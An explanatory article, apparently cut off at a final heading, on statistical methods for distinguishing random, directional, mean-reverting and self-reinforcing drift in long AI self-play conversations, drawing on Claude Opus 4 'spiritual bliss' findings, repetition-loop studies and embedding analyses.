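# Telling self-reinforcing drift from random walk in long AI conversations

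## How a long conversation can move: four kinds of change

A large language model is a program that continues text. It uses the whole conversation so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a sampling procedure picks one. People mostly use these models in short exchanges, but some conversations run for dozens of turns, and some are between two models with no person involved. Long conversations often end far from where they began. For example, two copies of one model may start with a greeting and a question and finish with one-word messages and rows of emoji.

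Researchers call such movement drift, a word that covers several processes that look alike in a single transcript. A conversation may wander by chance, so that a rerun from the same opening would end somewhere else. A constant tendency may push it in one direction throughout. It may approach a certain level and stay there. Or each move may make the next move in the same direction larger, so that a small difference in the opening turns has a large effect later. The distinction matters in practice because the type of process affects where a conversation twice as long would end up and whether a reminder halfway through would have a lasting effect. The tools for telling these processes apart come from time-series statistics, which palaeontologists also use to study much the same question in fossils.

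### From one message to a repeated process

A model writes a message one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the sampler draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved that this procedure is equivalent to a Markov chain, a random process in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present one. The present state is the whole text so far, up to the limit of the context window, which is the longest text the model can take as input. The opening message can influence turn 20 only if it, or something that followed from it, is still in that text.

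Whole messages follow the same pattern. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, wrote it as a(t+1) = F(a(t)), where a(t) is the text at step t and F is the model together with its instructions. In Tacheny's loops, the model receives only its latest output, along with a fixed instruction such as a request to paraphrase. A stray remark survives only if the next output preserves it. In a conversation, the model normally receives the full transcript, so the remark stays in the input for many turns.

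Chance enters through the sampler, whose main setting, temperature, makes word choices more or less random. If a model gives one token a probability of 80 percent and its only rival 20 percent, temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. Temperature 0.5 changes them to 94 and 6 percent, and temperature 2 changes them to 67 and 33. A number called the seed fixes the random draws, so a new seed gives a fresh run of the same setup. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) examined single replies from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Repeated runs of the same prompt differed in wording, and changed prompts and higher temperatures led to unique answers in nearly every run. In a conversation, each difference becomes part of the input for the next message and can grow or fade over many turns.

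Much of the research uses self-play, a conversation between two instances of the same model. An experimenter writes an opening prompt, then passes each instance's reply to the other. No person steers the conversation, so any movement must come from the model, the prompts and the sampling. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) used 20-turn debates to compare self-play with mixed-play, in which two different models talk to each other.

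To follow such a conversation numerically, researchers turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the text. A separate model computes these lists so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Ko and Geiping used 384 numbers per message and subtracted the average of all messages on the same topic, which made debates on different topics comparable. The sequence of embeddings is the conversation's trajectory, and its state at the last turn or turns is the endpoint. Simpler measures can also work, such as how often a certain word occurs in each message. Below, x(t) stands for any one such number at turn t. It only summarizes the conversation's full state, so two conversations with the same x(t) can differ in everything else. Tacheny likewise does not claim that the embedding space is the true state space of the process.

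### The Claude Opus 4 conversations

Drift in self-play became widely known through an observation by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a long document on the testing of Claude Opus 4 released with the model in May 2025, describes an experiment in which staff connected two instances of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Kyle Fish, who ran these experiments, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in August 2025 that the main aim was to learn about the model's preferences. He had expected the instances to pick a topic that interested them and chat about it.

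In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the two instances quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then moved on to profuse mutual gratitude and spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji in place of sentences, or nearly blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged without intentional training for it.

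The card supports this description with word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, on average 95.7 times. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5 percent, on average 53.8 times, and "love" in 95 percent, on average 52.8 times. Emoji use was much less even. The most common symbol, a circling star, appeared in 65.5 percent of the transcripts. A spiral symbol appeared in only 16.5 percent but averaged 15.0 uses per transcript, or about 3,000 in total, because a single conversation contained 2,725 of them. That conversation therefore supplied roughly nine tenths of the spirals, whereas the shared vocabulary appeared in nearly all the conversations.

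The same document reports two variations that help show how general the result is. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about 7 turns, typically after discussing consciousness and expressing thanks but before the spiritual phase. In automated safety tests, where Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13 percent of conversations reached the bliss state within 50 turns.

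In *Claude Finds God*, a later interview, the Anthropic researchers Sam Bowman and Fish describe the bliss state as the "default outcome" for Claude Opus 4, though a prompt that steers the conversation elsewhere can prevent it. Bowman had also written openings meant to elicit the doom-laden prophecy that circulates in online transcripts of models talking to each other, but almost none appeared, and the conversations kept reaching the bliss state instead. Both researchers describe distinct phases of ordinary discussion, speculation, a manic stage, and then calm and near-silence. No single word count can track all of these phases, because a count that rises in the manic stage must fall when the messages become nearly empty.

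The main weakness of this evidence here is that the published counts are totals per conversation. They show that the runs ended in similar places, but we would need turn-by-turn counts to tell whether the steps stayed constant, shrank or grew. Anthropic's staff lean toward mutual amplification between the two instances as the explanation, which is a claim about how the steps changed.

### One equation, four kinds of change

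A single recurrence can express all the candidates:

x(t+1) = c + φx(t) + noise

The next value consists of a constant c, the present value multiplied by a factor φ (the Greek letter phi), and a fresh random amount that averages zero. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. The lecture notes *Autoregressive Processes* describe φ as a "memory or feedback parameter". If φ is zero, the present value has no bearing on the next one. What φ does is easier to see after subtracting x(t) from both sides, which leaves the step:

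x(t+1) − x(t) = c + (φ − 1)x(t) + noise

When φ = 1, the middle term vanishes, so each step does not depend on the conversation's current position. If c = 0, the process is a random walk, whose steps have no preferred direction. Otherwise, the average position moves by c each turn.

When φ is between 0 and 1, the middle term pulls the value back toward zero, and the pull is stronger when the value is larger. This pull and the constant cancel at c/(1 − φ). The process tends to return to that level, a behavior called mean reversion.

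With φ above 1 the middle term has the same sign as the present value. A conversation that has moved up tends to move up further, by a larger amount each time, and one that has moved down tends to move further down. This is self-reinforcement. (Values of φ below zero make x(t) swing from one side to the other, which could occur where two speakers hold opposite roles.)

The table uses one set of numbers for each process. Every conversation starts at 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per turn. "Spread" means the standard deviation across many conversations with different seeds. About two thirds of them lie within one spread of the average.

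| Kind of change | c | φ | Average at turn 5 | Spread at turn 5 | Average at turn 30 | Spread at turn 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Steady push | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Mean reversion | 1 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Self-reinforcement | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 19.0 |

Real conversations will not fit so simple an equation exactly. The present value may depend on the last two or three turns, not just the last one. *Autoregressive Processes* gives the usual check, which is to fit the equation and then see whether the leftover errors are correlated from one turn to the next. If they are, the equation needs to include more than one previous turn.

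### Why one conversation cannot reveal a weak push

The steady push of 0.1 per turn adds up to 3.0 over 30 turns. The random steps partly cancel one another, so their spread grows only with the square root of the number of turns, reaching about 2.7 (0.5 × √30). The total push is therefore only slightly larger than this spread. About 14 percent of conversations with no push will finish at 3.0 or higher, and about 14 percent of conversations with the push will finish below their starting point. A researcher with one transcript that ended at 3.0 cannot tell which process produced it.

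The turn-by-turn record of that one conversation helps little, since 42 percent of its steps will go against the push. *Through Time and Across Traits*, an article on explanations of human evolution, notes that in fossil series a weak but persistent pressure looks like noise at a fine scale and like a trend at a coarse one. In the example here, the share of backward moves falls from 42 percent for single turns to 26 percent for blocks of ten turns. Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that the mean step is often easy to estimate, except where it is small compared with the step variance. The push in this example is small in that sense, at 0.1 against a variance of 0.25.

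More data can distinguish the push from chance, whether it comes from a longer conversation or from repeated ones. Over 100 turns, the push adds 10 while the spread reaches only 5, but a conversation that long may reach the context window limit or change character partway through. If the 30-turn conversation is instead repeated seven times with new seeds, the average of the runs has a chance spread of about 1.0, while the push still adds 3.0. At the usual 5 percent threshold, a test on that average would detect the push roughly four times out of five.

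Repeated runs also provide a second kind of evidence, the distance between runs. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) compares self-play dialogues from many models, with five baseline runs per model. Most models' dialogues differed little from run to run, but those of GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 each took a different path. In a random walk, runs spread apart as they move away from the starting point. If several runs end up far from the opening but close together, something other than chance moved them, although their closeness alone does not show whether they were pushed in the same direction or pulled toward the same level.

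### A pull that resembles a push

Mean reversion can look like a steady push in the early turns. With c = 1 and φ = 0.8, the resting level is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. Without noise, a value that starts at 0 moves to 1.0, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 over the first four turns. It climbs by about 0.8 per turn over the first three, so someone who mistook this for a steady push would forecast a value of about 24 at turn 30. The actual value is 5.0, because each turn closes one fifth of the remaining gap. The value is halfway to the resting level after about three turns and reaches 4.5 by turn 10.

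Under mean reversion, the steps shrink (1.0, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51). But noise of 0.5 per turn hides the difference between a step of 1.0 and one of 0.64 in any single conversation, so detecting the shrinkage takes either many runs or enough turns to see the value stop climbing. The spread among runs is a clearer sign. It keeps growing under a push, to 2.7 at turn 30 and 5 at turn 100, but levels off at about 0.83 under mean reversion, because the pull removes old random displacements as fast as new ones arrive.

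In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied this arithmetic to conversations. At each turn, they measured how far a model's word probabilities were from a reference model's, then regressed the change in that distance per turn on its current value. A negative slope corresponds to φ below 1 and indicates a restoring force. The distance at which the fitted line crosses zero estimates the resting level.

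Levelling off is not reassuring by itself, because the conversation may revert to a level that nobody wanted. In the example, the value ends five units from where it began, farther than the steady push moved it in 30 turns.

### Growth that feeds on itself and then stops

The self-reinforcing process in the table has no preferred direction, so its average stays at zero while the typical distance from zero grows. With φ = 1.1, the spread at turn 30 is 19, seven times that of the random walk. Early chance movements also have lasting effects. About 79 percent of the conversations that are above zero at turn 5 are above zero at turn 30, compared with 63 percent for the random walk. At turn 5, however, the two processes are hard to tell apart, with a spread of 1.4 for the self-reinforcing process and 1.1 for the random walk.

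No conversation can follow this equation for long. A message can contain only so many spiral symbols, and a share of words cannot exceed 100 percent. A more realistic model lets the growth slow down as the value approaches a ceiling. The standard choice is the logistic curve, here with a ceiling of 5:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)/5)

The value starts at 0.1, and its first step is 0.05. By turn 5 the value is 0.7 and the steps have reached 0.3. The steps are largest, a little over 0.6, around turn 10, when the value passes 3.1. They then shrink, and the value reaches 4.9 by turn 15 and stays close to 5. Near zero the process behaves like the simple equation with φ = 1.5, so any displacement grows by half each turn, while near the ceiling it behaves like the same equation with φ = 0.5, so half of any displacement from 5 disappears each turn. The process changes from one regime to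 the other at 2.5, halfway to the ceiling.

A self-reinforcing process can therefore have a stable endpoint, so the endpoint alone cannot distinguish self-reinforcement from mean reversion. The logistic curve and the mean-reverting example both finish at 5, but the logistic steps grow in the early turns, while the mean-reverting steps shrink from the start. A study that records only where conversations end, or that begins measuring at turn 10, will miss this difference.

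Repeated text can produce this shape. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), researchers repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a model's input and found that the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. A probability has to flatten as it nears 1, so the flattening alone could be an artefact of the scale. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) avoided that problem by using log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement, which have no ceiling. They repeated passages up to 200 times on eleven models. The log-odds climbed steeply over the first few repetitions and in most models rose slowly afterwards, to between 6 and 18. (A value of 6 means a probability of 99.75 percent.) The slowing is therefore not an artefact of the scale.

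Repetition is not always self-reinforcing, though. For *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Charilaos Pipis and colleagues trained models on artificial step-by-step traces. With ordinary training traces, the probability of going back to the start stayed roughly constant no matter how often the model had already done so. When one trace in a thousand did nothing but loop, that probability rose toward 1 as a loop went on. Both models can produce repetitive text, but repetition makes further repetition more likely only in the model trained with looping traces.

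### Attractors, basins and absorbing states

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that conversations from many starting points approach and return to after small disturbances. The level 5 is an attractor in both the mean-reverting and logistic examples. Zero is not an attractor in the logistic example, because a conversation at exactly zero stays there, but any upward displacement, however small, moves it away permanently.

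The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points from which conversations end there. Replacing x(t)/5 with (x(t)/5)² in the bracket of the logistic equation gives a process with two attractors. Any start between 0 and 5 leads up to 5, and any start between −5 and 0 leads down to −5, so zero is the boundary between the two basins. Noise can push a conversation across this boundary while it is still near zero, and the feedback then carries it to the other attractor. Different seeds would therefore give different endpoints from the same opening, but the endpoints would still fall into two tight groups, which a random walk would not produce.

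Researchers use these words more loosely, which affects how to read their results. Ko and Geiping use "attractor-like basins", by analogy with the mathematical term, for the bounded regions in which a model's self-play conversations end. Their "basin" is thus a set of endpoints rather than starting points. They claim that the regions recur across topics and seeds, which does not establish that a conversation would return to one after a disturbance. Tacheny defines an attractor as the centre of a stretch of the trajectory in which successive texts stay similar, so a single run that lingers somewhere already has one. Tacheny classifies loops as contractive (settling in one cluster), oscillatory (cycling among several) or exploratory (never settling). A random walk, a steady push and unchecked self-reinforcement would all count as exploratory, because the classification is based on the shape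 of the path rather than its cause.

An absorbing state is one that a conversation may enter by chance and then hardly ever leaves. Nothing needs to draw the conversation toward it beforehand. If two models have a 5 percent chance in every turn of starting to exchange farewells, and never stop once they start, 79 percent of conversations will consist of farewells after 30 turns, and 92 percent after 50. The agreement among runs looks like the effect of a strong attractor, but these conversations did not move toward the state before they entered it. By the same arithmetic, a constant chance of 0.3 percent per turn would be enough to account for the 13 percent of safety tests in which Claude Opus 4 reached the bliss state within 50 turns. The sample transcript from those tests does pass through an intermediate stage, in which talk of criminal logistics has given way to talk of "profound beauty",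 and this looks more like a gradual approach than a sudden entry, though it is only one transcript.

In the strict mathematical sense, an absorbing state is one that has zero chance of being left. Whether a language model can have such a state depends on the sampler. Chen and Wang proved that if the sampler only rescales the temperature, every token keeps a positive probability, so an exit always exists. But many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens up to a total probability of, for example, 90 percent and discards the rest. Once the token that continues a loop has 90 percent of the probability by itself, it is the only candidate left, so the loop can't break at that position. If this happens at every position in every later repetition, the loop is permanent. With top-p at 0.9, between 71 and 100 percent of the test passages, depending on the model, stayed locked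 in this way through the last ten repetitions.

In practice, a loop with a tiny chance of escape has nearly the same effect as a permanent one. Chen and Wang let two models write structured text such as tables and lists at temperature 0.6 with no tokens discarded, so no loop was strictly permanent. Still, 53 of 360 texts from Qwen3-4B and 40 of 360 from Llama 3.1 8B looped until they hit the length limit, compared with 59 and 54 under each developer's default sampler. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) describes similar behavior in a procedure that redraws a sentence piece by piece, which stays in "trap states" for thousands of steps at moderate to low temperatures. Mathematicians call such traps metastable, meaning that the process will eventually leave them. In a 30-turn conversation, leaving eventually is little different from never leaving, so the looser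 definition, "hardly ever leaves", is the useful one.

Exact traps arise most easily in a loop without randomness. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) covers texts that a model reprocesses again and again. If the model always takes the most likely token, the chain typically ends in one fixed sentence or a short cycle of sentences, because the same input always gives the same output and one exact recurrence fixes everything after it. Random sampling makes it take longer for anything to recur. In a conversation, however, the transcript grows with every message, so the exact input does not recur. An absorbing state in a conversation therefore has to be a type of message, such as farewells or blank lines, and the researcher must decide which messages count as the same type.

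Zekri and colleagues proved that a language model, treated as a Markov chain, has exactly one long-run distribution over texts, regardless of the prompt. In the very long run, then, all openings would lead to the same mix of states. But their bound on the speed of convergence applies only once the text has filled the context window, so it implies nothing about a conversation that still fits inside. Convergence can also take an extremely long time. A toy model they trained, with a vocabulary of two symbols and a window of three, needed about 30 steps to converge at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1, and it had not converged after a million at temperature 0.2. If conversations from different openings meet within 30 turns, the theorem does not explain it, nor does it rule out conversations staying apart for any practical length.

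### Directional is not the same as self-reinforcing

Direction and self-reinforcement are independent properties, though reports on drift often treat a consistent direction as a sign of feedback. A series is directional if its average step differs from zero. *Through Time and Across Traits* states this definition for fossils and adds that the size of the fluctuations doesn't matter, so small steps with a consistent bias are directional, unlike large steps that cancel. A series is self-reinforcing if its steps depend on where the conversation has already got to, such that having moved one way makes a further move that way larger or more likely.

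Drift can be directional, self-reinforcing, both, or neither. The random walk is neither. The steady push is directional, but its steps are no larger at 10 than at 1. The example with c = 0 and φ = 1.1 is self-reinforcing, but across many runs, as many conversations go down as up. With c = 0.1 and φ = 1.1, drift is both, and the push that added 3.0 over 30 turns now leads to an average of 16.4. Finding that conversations drift the same way in run after run is therefore evidence of direction, but this can happen without any feedback, for example when a system prompt asks for slightly more warmth than the last reply.

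Plotting each step against the value before it is a sensible first check for feedback, which would show up as an upward slope. But an outside influence that grows over time can produce the same slope. In one of their tests, Dongre and colleagues gave models fixed rules for format and tone and then, over eight turns, made increasingly strong requests that conflicted with those rules. If the steps in such a conversation grow, the increasing strength of the requests may be the whole reason.

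Setting the earlier text by hand avoids this problem. Jin Xu and colleagues did this for single sentences in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), which named the self-reinforcement effect in repeated text. They wrote the repetitions into the input themselves, partly because models do not always fall into loops on their own and partly because natural loops contain small variations that spoil the measurement. The probability of the next repetition rose with almost every copy they added. Only the number of copies had changed, so the earlier text must have caused the rise.

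## Direction: measuring a conversation's path in embedding space

The recurrence x(t+1) = c + φx(t) + noise describes a single number, but an embedding contains several hundred, and a conversation can move along any combination of them. To test for direction, a researcher has to turn the transcript into a series of positions, then reduce that series to a few quantities whose expected values differ among a random walk, a push and a pull.

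### From transcript to trajectory

Studies usually embed one message at a time, many of them with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small open model that produces 384 numbers per text. Morse, Runfola and Ford (2026), in *Comment-level Topic Drift Analysis in the Reddit Corpus*, applied it to 12.7 billion comments and cut each one at 128 tokens to fit the model's input. Messages in self-play can run to several paragraphs, so cutting them at 128 tokens would leave only their openings. Splitting a long message into parts and averaging their embeddings avoids this.

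Researchers usually scale every embedding to length 1 and compare pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At that length, the squared distance between two vectors equals 2 × (1 − similarity), so a similarity of 0.8 means a squared distance of 0.4. Subtracting an average embedding also helps, because it removes what the messages have in common. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* uses the average of 2,065 messages and leaves out the opening message that all the conversations share. An opening prompt is typically an instruction that resembles none of the replies, so including it would add a large first step to every conversation's path.

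### What each kind of change predicts

The simplest measure is the similarity of each message to the previous one, which gives the size of each step but not its direction. Comparing each message with the first gives its distance from the start. Dividing the final distance (the net displacement) by the path length (the sum of the step lengths) gives a ratio between 0 and 1 that measures how straight the path is. In a random walk with many dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular, so 30 steps of length 1 end about √30, or 5.5, from the start, for a ratio of about 0.18.

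Squared displacement is the average squared distance between messages k turns apart. *Mean square displacement for a discrete centroid model of cell motion* explains why all such pairs can be pooled. The steps of a simple random walk behave the same at every time and place, so only the gap between two points matters. For such a walk, the average is k times the squared length of one step. A steady push adds a second term that grows with k². With a push of 0.1 per turn and noise of 0.5, the total is 0.25k + 0.01k². The two terms are equal only at 25 turns, so the curve for a short conversation is nearly a straight line. Under mean reversion, squared displacement flattens once the conversation has reached its mean level.

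Biologists use the same measure for moving cells. *Colonizing while migrating* followed 21 solitary precursor cells of the gut's nervous system, estimated their average drift, then fitted squared displacement to a power of time. A power of 1 indicates a random walk, and a power of 2 indicates straight-line motion. The drift was 0.020 micrometres per minute along each axis, with standard deviations of 0.062 and 0.078, and the biologists concluded that the motion was unbiased. But if those figures describe the spread among cells, the uncertainty of the average is smaller by a factor of √21, at about 0.014 and 0.017. The data are then still compatible with zero drift, but by a much narrower margin. Anyone who averages repeated conversations could also mistake the spread among them for the uncertainty of their average.

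The correlation between successive steps distinguishes a random walk from fluctuation around a fixed level. In a random walk it is 0, because the steps are independent. If each message is instead an independent draw around a fixed level, the correlation is −0.5, because a message that lands far from that level produces a large step outward and then a large step back. To derive this value, let v be the variance of each draw. Each step is the difference of two independent draws, so its variance is 2v. The successive steps x(t+1) − x(t) and x(t+2) − x(t+1) share only x(t+1), which has a plus sign in the first and a minus sign in the second, so their covariance is −v. The correlation is therefore −v/2v, or −0.5.

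For mean reversion in general, the correlation is −(1 − φ)/2, which is only −0.1 when φ = 0.8. If each message is measured by a single number, the correlation estimated from one 30-step conversation has a chance error of about 0.18, enough to hide a correlation that small. Each embedding dimension provides another estimate, so if the messages vary independently in 40 dimensions, the error falls to about 0.03.

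| Kind of change | Squared displacement over k turns | Net displacement ÷ path length | Correlation of successive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Proportional to k | 0.18 after 30 steps, still falling | 0 |
| Steady push | Gains a term in k² | Levels off above 0 | 0, after subtracting the mean step |
| Mean reversion | Rises, then flattens | Falls toward 0 | Between 0 and −0.5 |
| Independent draws around a level | Flat from the first turn | 0.03 after 30 steps | −0.5 |
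| Self-reinforcement | Grows faster and faster, up to a ceiling | Rises | Positive; from 0.1 to 0.9 over 30 turns when φ = 1.1 |
| Alternation between two states | Zigzags | Close to 0 | Close to −1 |

Incidental wording is one of several things that can blur these predictions in real conversations. If a topic wanders at random and each message's phrasing adds independent noise as large as one step of the topic, the correlation is −0.33, the same as for mean reversion with φ = 0.33. Squared displacement can separate the two cases, since it keeps growing for the wandering topic.

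Persistence can also be mistaken for drift. *Dynamic Approach to Space and Habitat Use Based on Biased Random Bridges* describes animals that hold a heading for a while, so their movement looks like drift over short stretches and like a random walk over long ones. A conversation that takes four messages to work through each subtopic would show the same pattern. *An integrated path for spatial capture–recapture and animal movement modeling* starts with a simple random walk and adds a fraction of the last step to model persistence, or a fraction of the distance to some location to model attraction. Fitting both models to the same conversation would show whether its next step depends on its recent heading or its current position.

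Smoothing also distorts the correlation between successive steps. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* plots rolling means over three turns, which makes the paths easier to see. Successive rolling means share most of their messages, so a random walk smoothed this way has a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0, and independent draws around a fixed level have a correlation of 0 instead of −0.5. A researcher who computed the correlation from the smoothed series would mistake fluctuation around a fixed level for a random walk.

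### Why growing distance from the start proves nothing

Ko and Geiping observed that conversations gradually move away from their initial topic. A random walk would also do this, because its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time.

Comparing conditions is more useful. *The AI's Poker Face (2026)* measured semantic distance in spoken conversations between people and a language model. In a condition labelled "too far", the conversation kept moving away from its initial context. In the other conditions, the distance stayed fairly stable and fell somewhat in later turns. If the steps were the same size in all conditions, random wandering would have raised the distance in all of them. However, the speaker-by-speaker comparison covers only the first six turns, and the paper calls its embedding analysis exploratory.

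Levelling off is ambiguous for a different reason, which is that a random walk can also level off. Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, which limits how far the walk can get from its start. If consecutive messages have an average similarity of 0.8 and each step otherwise goes in a random direction, the expected similarity to the start after k steps is 0.8 to the power k. This is 0.33 after 5 steps and 0.11 after 10, so later steps can lower it only slightly. Distance from the start then flattens even though no topic or style is pulling the conversation back. A researcher who sees a plateau should first check whether similarity to the start has fallen to that of two unrelated messages. If it has levelled off well above that, the limit on distance doesn't explain the plateau.

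### Smooth curves in principal-component plots

Researchers often plot trajectories with principal component analysis because 384 dimensions can't be viewed directly. The method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with most of the remaining variation, and so on. A conversation that traces a smooth arc across the first two components seems to be following a course.

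But a pure random walk also traces a smooth arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long random walk with many more dimensions than steps, the kth principal component contains 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first component therefore contains 61 percent and the second 15 percent, so a two-dimensional plot captures about three quarters of the variance. The position along component k after t of n steps follows cos(πkt/n). The walk moves from one end of the first component to the other while going out and back along the second, so the two together form a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched these curves closely.

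This happens because nearly perpendicular steps make squared distance grow with the time between two points. The early and late points are farthest apart, so the first component mostly separates early from late. Conversations are much shorter than the walks in the proof, but this makes little difference. *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* (Moore and Ahmed, 2017) had already given the variances for walks of any length, and for 30 points the first component again accounts for 61 percent of the variance.

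The plot still rules out some possibilities. Independent draws around a fixed level spread their variance evenly over the components, apart from sampling error, so a dominant first component is evidence against them. A constant push would raise the first component's share above 61 percent. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw such an excess when they followed the parameters of an image-recognition network during training. But in a walk with few effective dimensions, the share varies a lot by chance, so a researcher needs simulated walks to judge whether a share of, say, 70 percent is unusual.

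Their results on mean reversion affect how to read the rest of the plot. In many dimensions, a mean-reverting process almost never returns to its mean. It stays at a roughly constant distance from it, which for φ = 0.8 is about 1.7 times the typical length of the noise in one step. The average position of a conversation's messages can therefore be far from all of them.

Moore and Ahmed's remedy is to calculate the components from the first half of a walk and apply them to the second half. When they did this with a simulated 100-dimensional walk, the first component's dominance largely disappeared. For conversations, one could calculate the components from half the runs and plot the other half. The plot would still show a direction that the runs share, but not arcs that come from each run's own random walk. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, caution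 neuroscientists that this class of methods optimizes particular statistical features, which may not match the most intuitive explanation.

### Tacheny's loops of paraphrase and negation

Tacheny applied the classification of loops as contractive, oscillatory or exploratory to two examples. Both started from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations" and ran for 50 iterations on DeepSeek-R1 8B, a small open model, at temperature 0.8. In one, the model had to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly. In the other, it had to summarize the text in one sentence and then negate its main idea in an abstract way. The published results cover one run of each.

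Tacheny converted cosine similarity to a scale fitted to human judgments, then searched for clusters, meaning stretches in which successive texts had a similarity of at least 0.8 and stayed within a set radius of their common centre. The search used radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and allowed two violations in a row.

In the paraphrase loop, successive texts had similarities of 0.82 to 0.95, and similarity to the original sentence settled near 0.75. A random walk with steps of that size should have lost nearly all similarity to its start within 20 iterations (0.85 to the power 20 is 0.04), so even allowing for the converted scale, the loop does not look like a random walk. The instruction can't have pulled the text back to the original sentence, because that sentence was no longer in the model's input. Most likely, the model tends to phrase this idea in certain ways.

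It is less clear whether the loop contracted, meaning it moved less and less. The number of clusters fell from five to two to one as the radius grew, so when the loop appears to settle depends on the radius chosen. At the middle radius, the spread within clusters fell from 0.18 in the first to 0.15 in the second. Tacheny reports a steady decrease at every radius, but at the smallest one the five clusters had spreads of 0.065, 0.040, 0.040, 0.097 and 0.080. These figures also omit outliers, which made up 9 of the 30 texts in the second cluster at the middle radius.

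The sentence tended to get longer over the run, a trend that the similarity scores do not measure. It had 11, 15, 20, 18, 22 and 27 words at iterations 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The final version has music "fostering connections across cultures and time zones". A loop can stay in place by one measure while drifting by another, although with a single run the growth in length could be chance.

In the negation loop, similarity between successive texts was mostly between 0.2 and 0.6, and similarity to the original sentence was mostly below 0.2. The search found no cluster at any radius. Tacheny classified the loop as exploratory, with unbounded divergence, and reported that neither loop oscillated. These results don't distinguish the negation loop from a random walk with large steps, which would also lose its similarity to the start within a few iterations and form no clusters.

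The published texts suggest a more orderly pattern than either. From iteration 20 to 50, every even-numbered text describes reality or truth as fluid, subjective or chaotic, and every odd-numbered one describes it as fixed, objective or ordered. Iteration 48 begins "Chaos reigns supreme" and iteration 49 "Order prevails". An instruction to negate the last sentence would naturally produce this two-step cycle, and Tacheny's appendix mentions "continuous oscillation between opposing philosophical positions". The cluster search could not have found the cycle because it requires successive texts to be similar, and these are opposites.

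Comparing each text with the one two iterations earlier would reveal the alternation, as would the correlation between successive steps. That correlation should be close to −1 if the alternation is clean and between −0.5 and −1 if it is noisy. The two opposing positions also shift slowly, from subjective versus objective in iterations 30–39 to chaos versus order in iterations 40–49. This slower movement might well be a random walk, which analysing the odd and even texts as separate series could test.

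Tacheny's search could also make the opposite error and find an attractor when nothing is attracting the text. In a random walk with very small steps, where each text has a similarity of 0.99 to the one before, the text would still have a similarity of 0.82 to its start after 20 steps. The search would find a cluster in this walk and therefore count it as an attractor. Running simulated random walks through the same search would have shown how often this happens.

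### Building a null model

A null model should remove only what the test is meant to detect. Shuffling the messages removes all dependence on time, so the result behaves like independent draws. A test against this null would strongly reject even a random walk. Two messages picked at random from a 30-message conversation are on average about 10 turns apart, so neighbouring messages in a random walk have roughly a tenth of the squared distance of random pairs. A significant result therefore shows that the order matters, which would also be true of a random walk.

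Shuffling the steps instead of the messages changes only the order of the movements. It can reveal persistence, but it cannot test for direction, because the same steps add up to the same displacement in any order. The test that Morse and colleagues describe has this problem. They grouped Reddit comments into topics by month and calculated how large each topic's mean step was relative to the variation among its steps. They then describe shuffling the time order of the steps 10,000 times and using the share of shuffles with a result at least as large as the real one as the p-value. Shuffling changes neither the mean nor the variation, so every p-value should equal 1. The published p-values range from 0.001 to 0.942, so the actual calculation presumably differed from the description.

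The results still illustrate why distance and direction need separate tests. The "conspiracy" topic moved farthest, by 0.387, but had a p-value of 0.285. The "scientific" topic moved slightly less, by 0.354, with a p-value of 0.003. If these p-values are sound, the conspiracy topic moved farther without showing a consistent direction.

To test for direction, a researcher can keep each step but reverse it with probability one half. The altered paths are random walks with exactly the original step lengths, and the share of them that end at least as far from the start as the real conversation is the p-value. Simulated walks with matched step lengths but random directions are an alternative, though language does not vary equally in all directions. Morse and colleagues needed only 45 components to capture more than 90 percent of the variance in their topics' steps, so simulated steps should have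 the same uneven spread. (Their test statistic would need fewer components for a 30-message conversation, which has only 29 steps and cannot provide a usable estimate of how 45 components vary together.)

This test may miss a weak push because incidental wording makes the real steps partly cancel. The reversed steps of a simulated path do not cancel in this way, so the null paths wander too far. Averaging the messages in separate blocks of about five before calculating the steps reduces the problem. A significant result would still not distinguish a push from a pull toward a distant level. Telling them apart requires the regression of step on position.

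### Shuffle tests in the agent-community study

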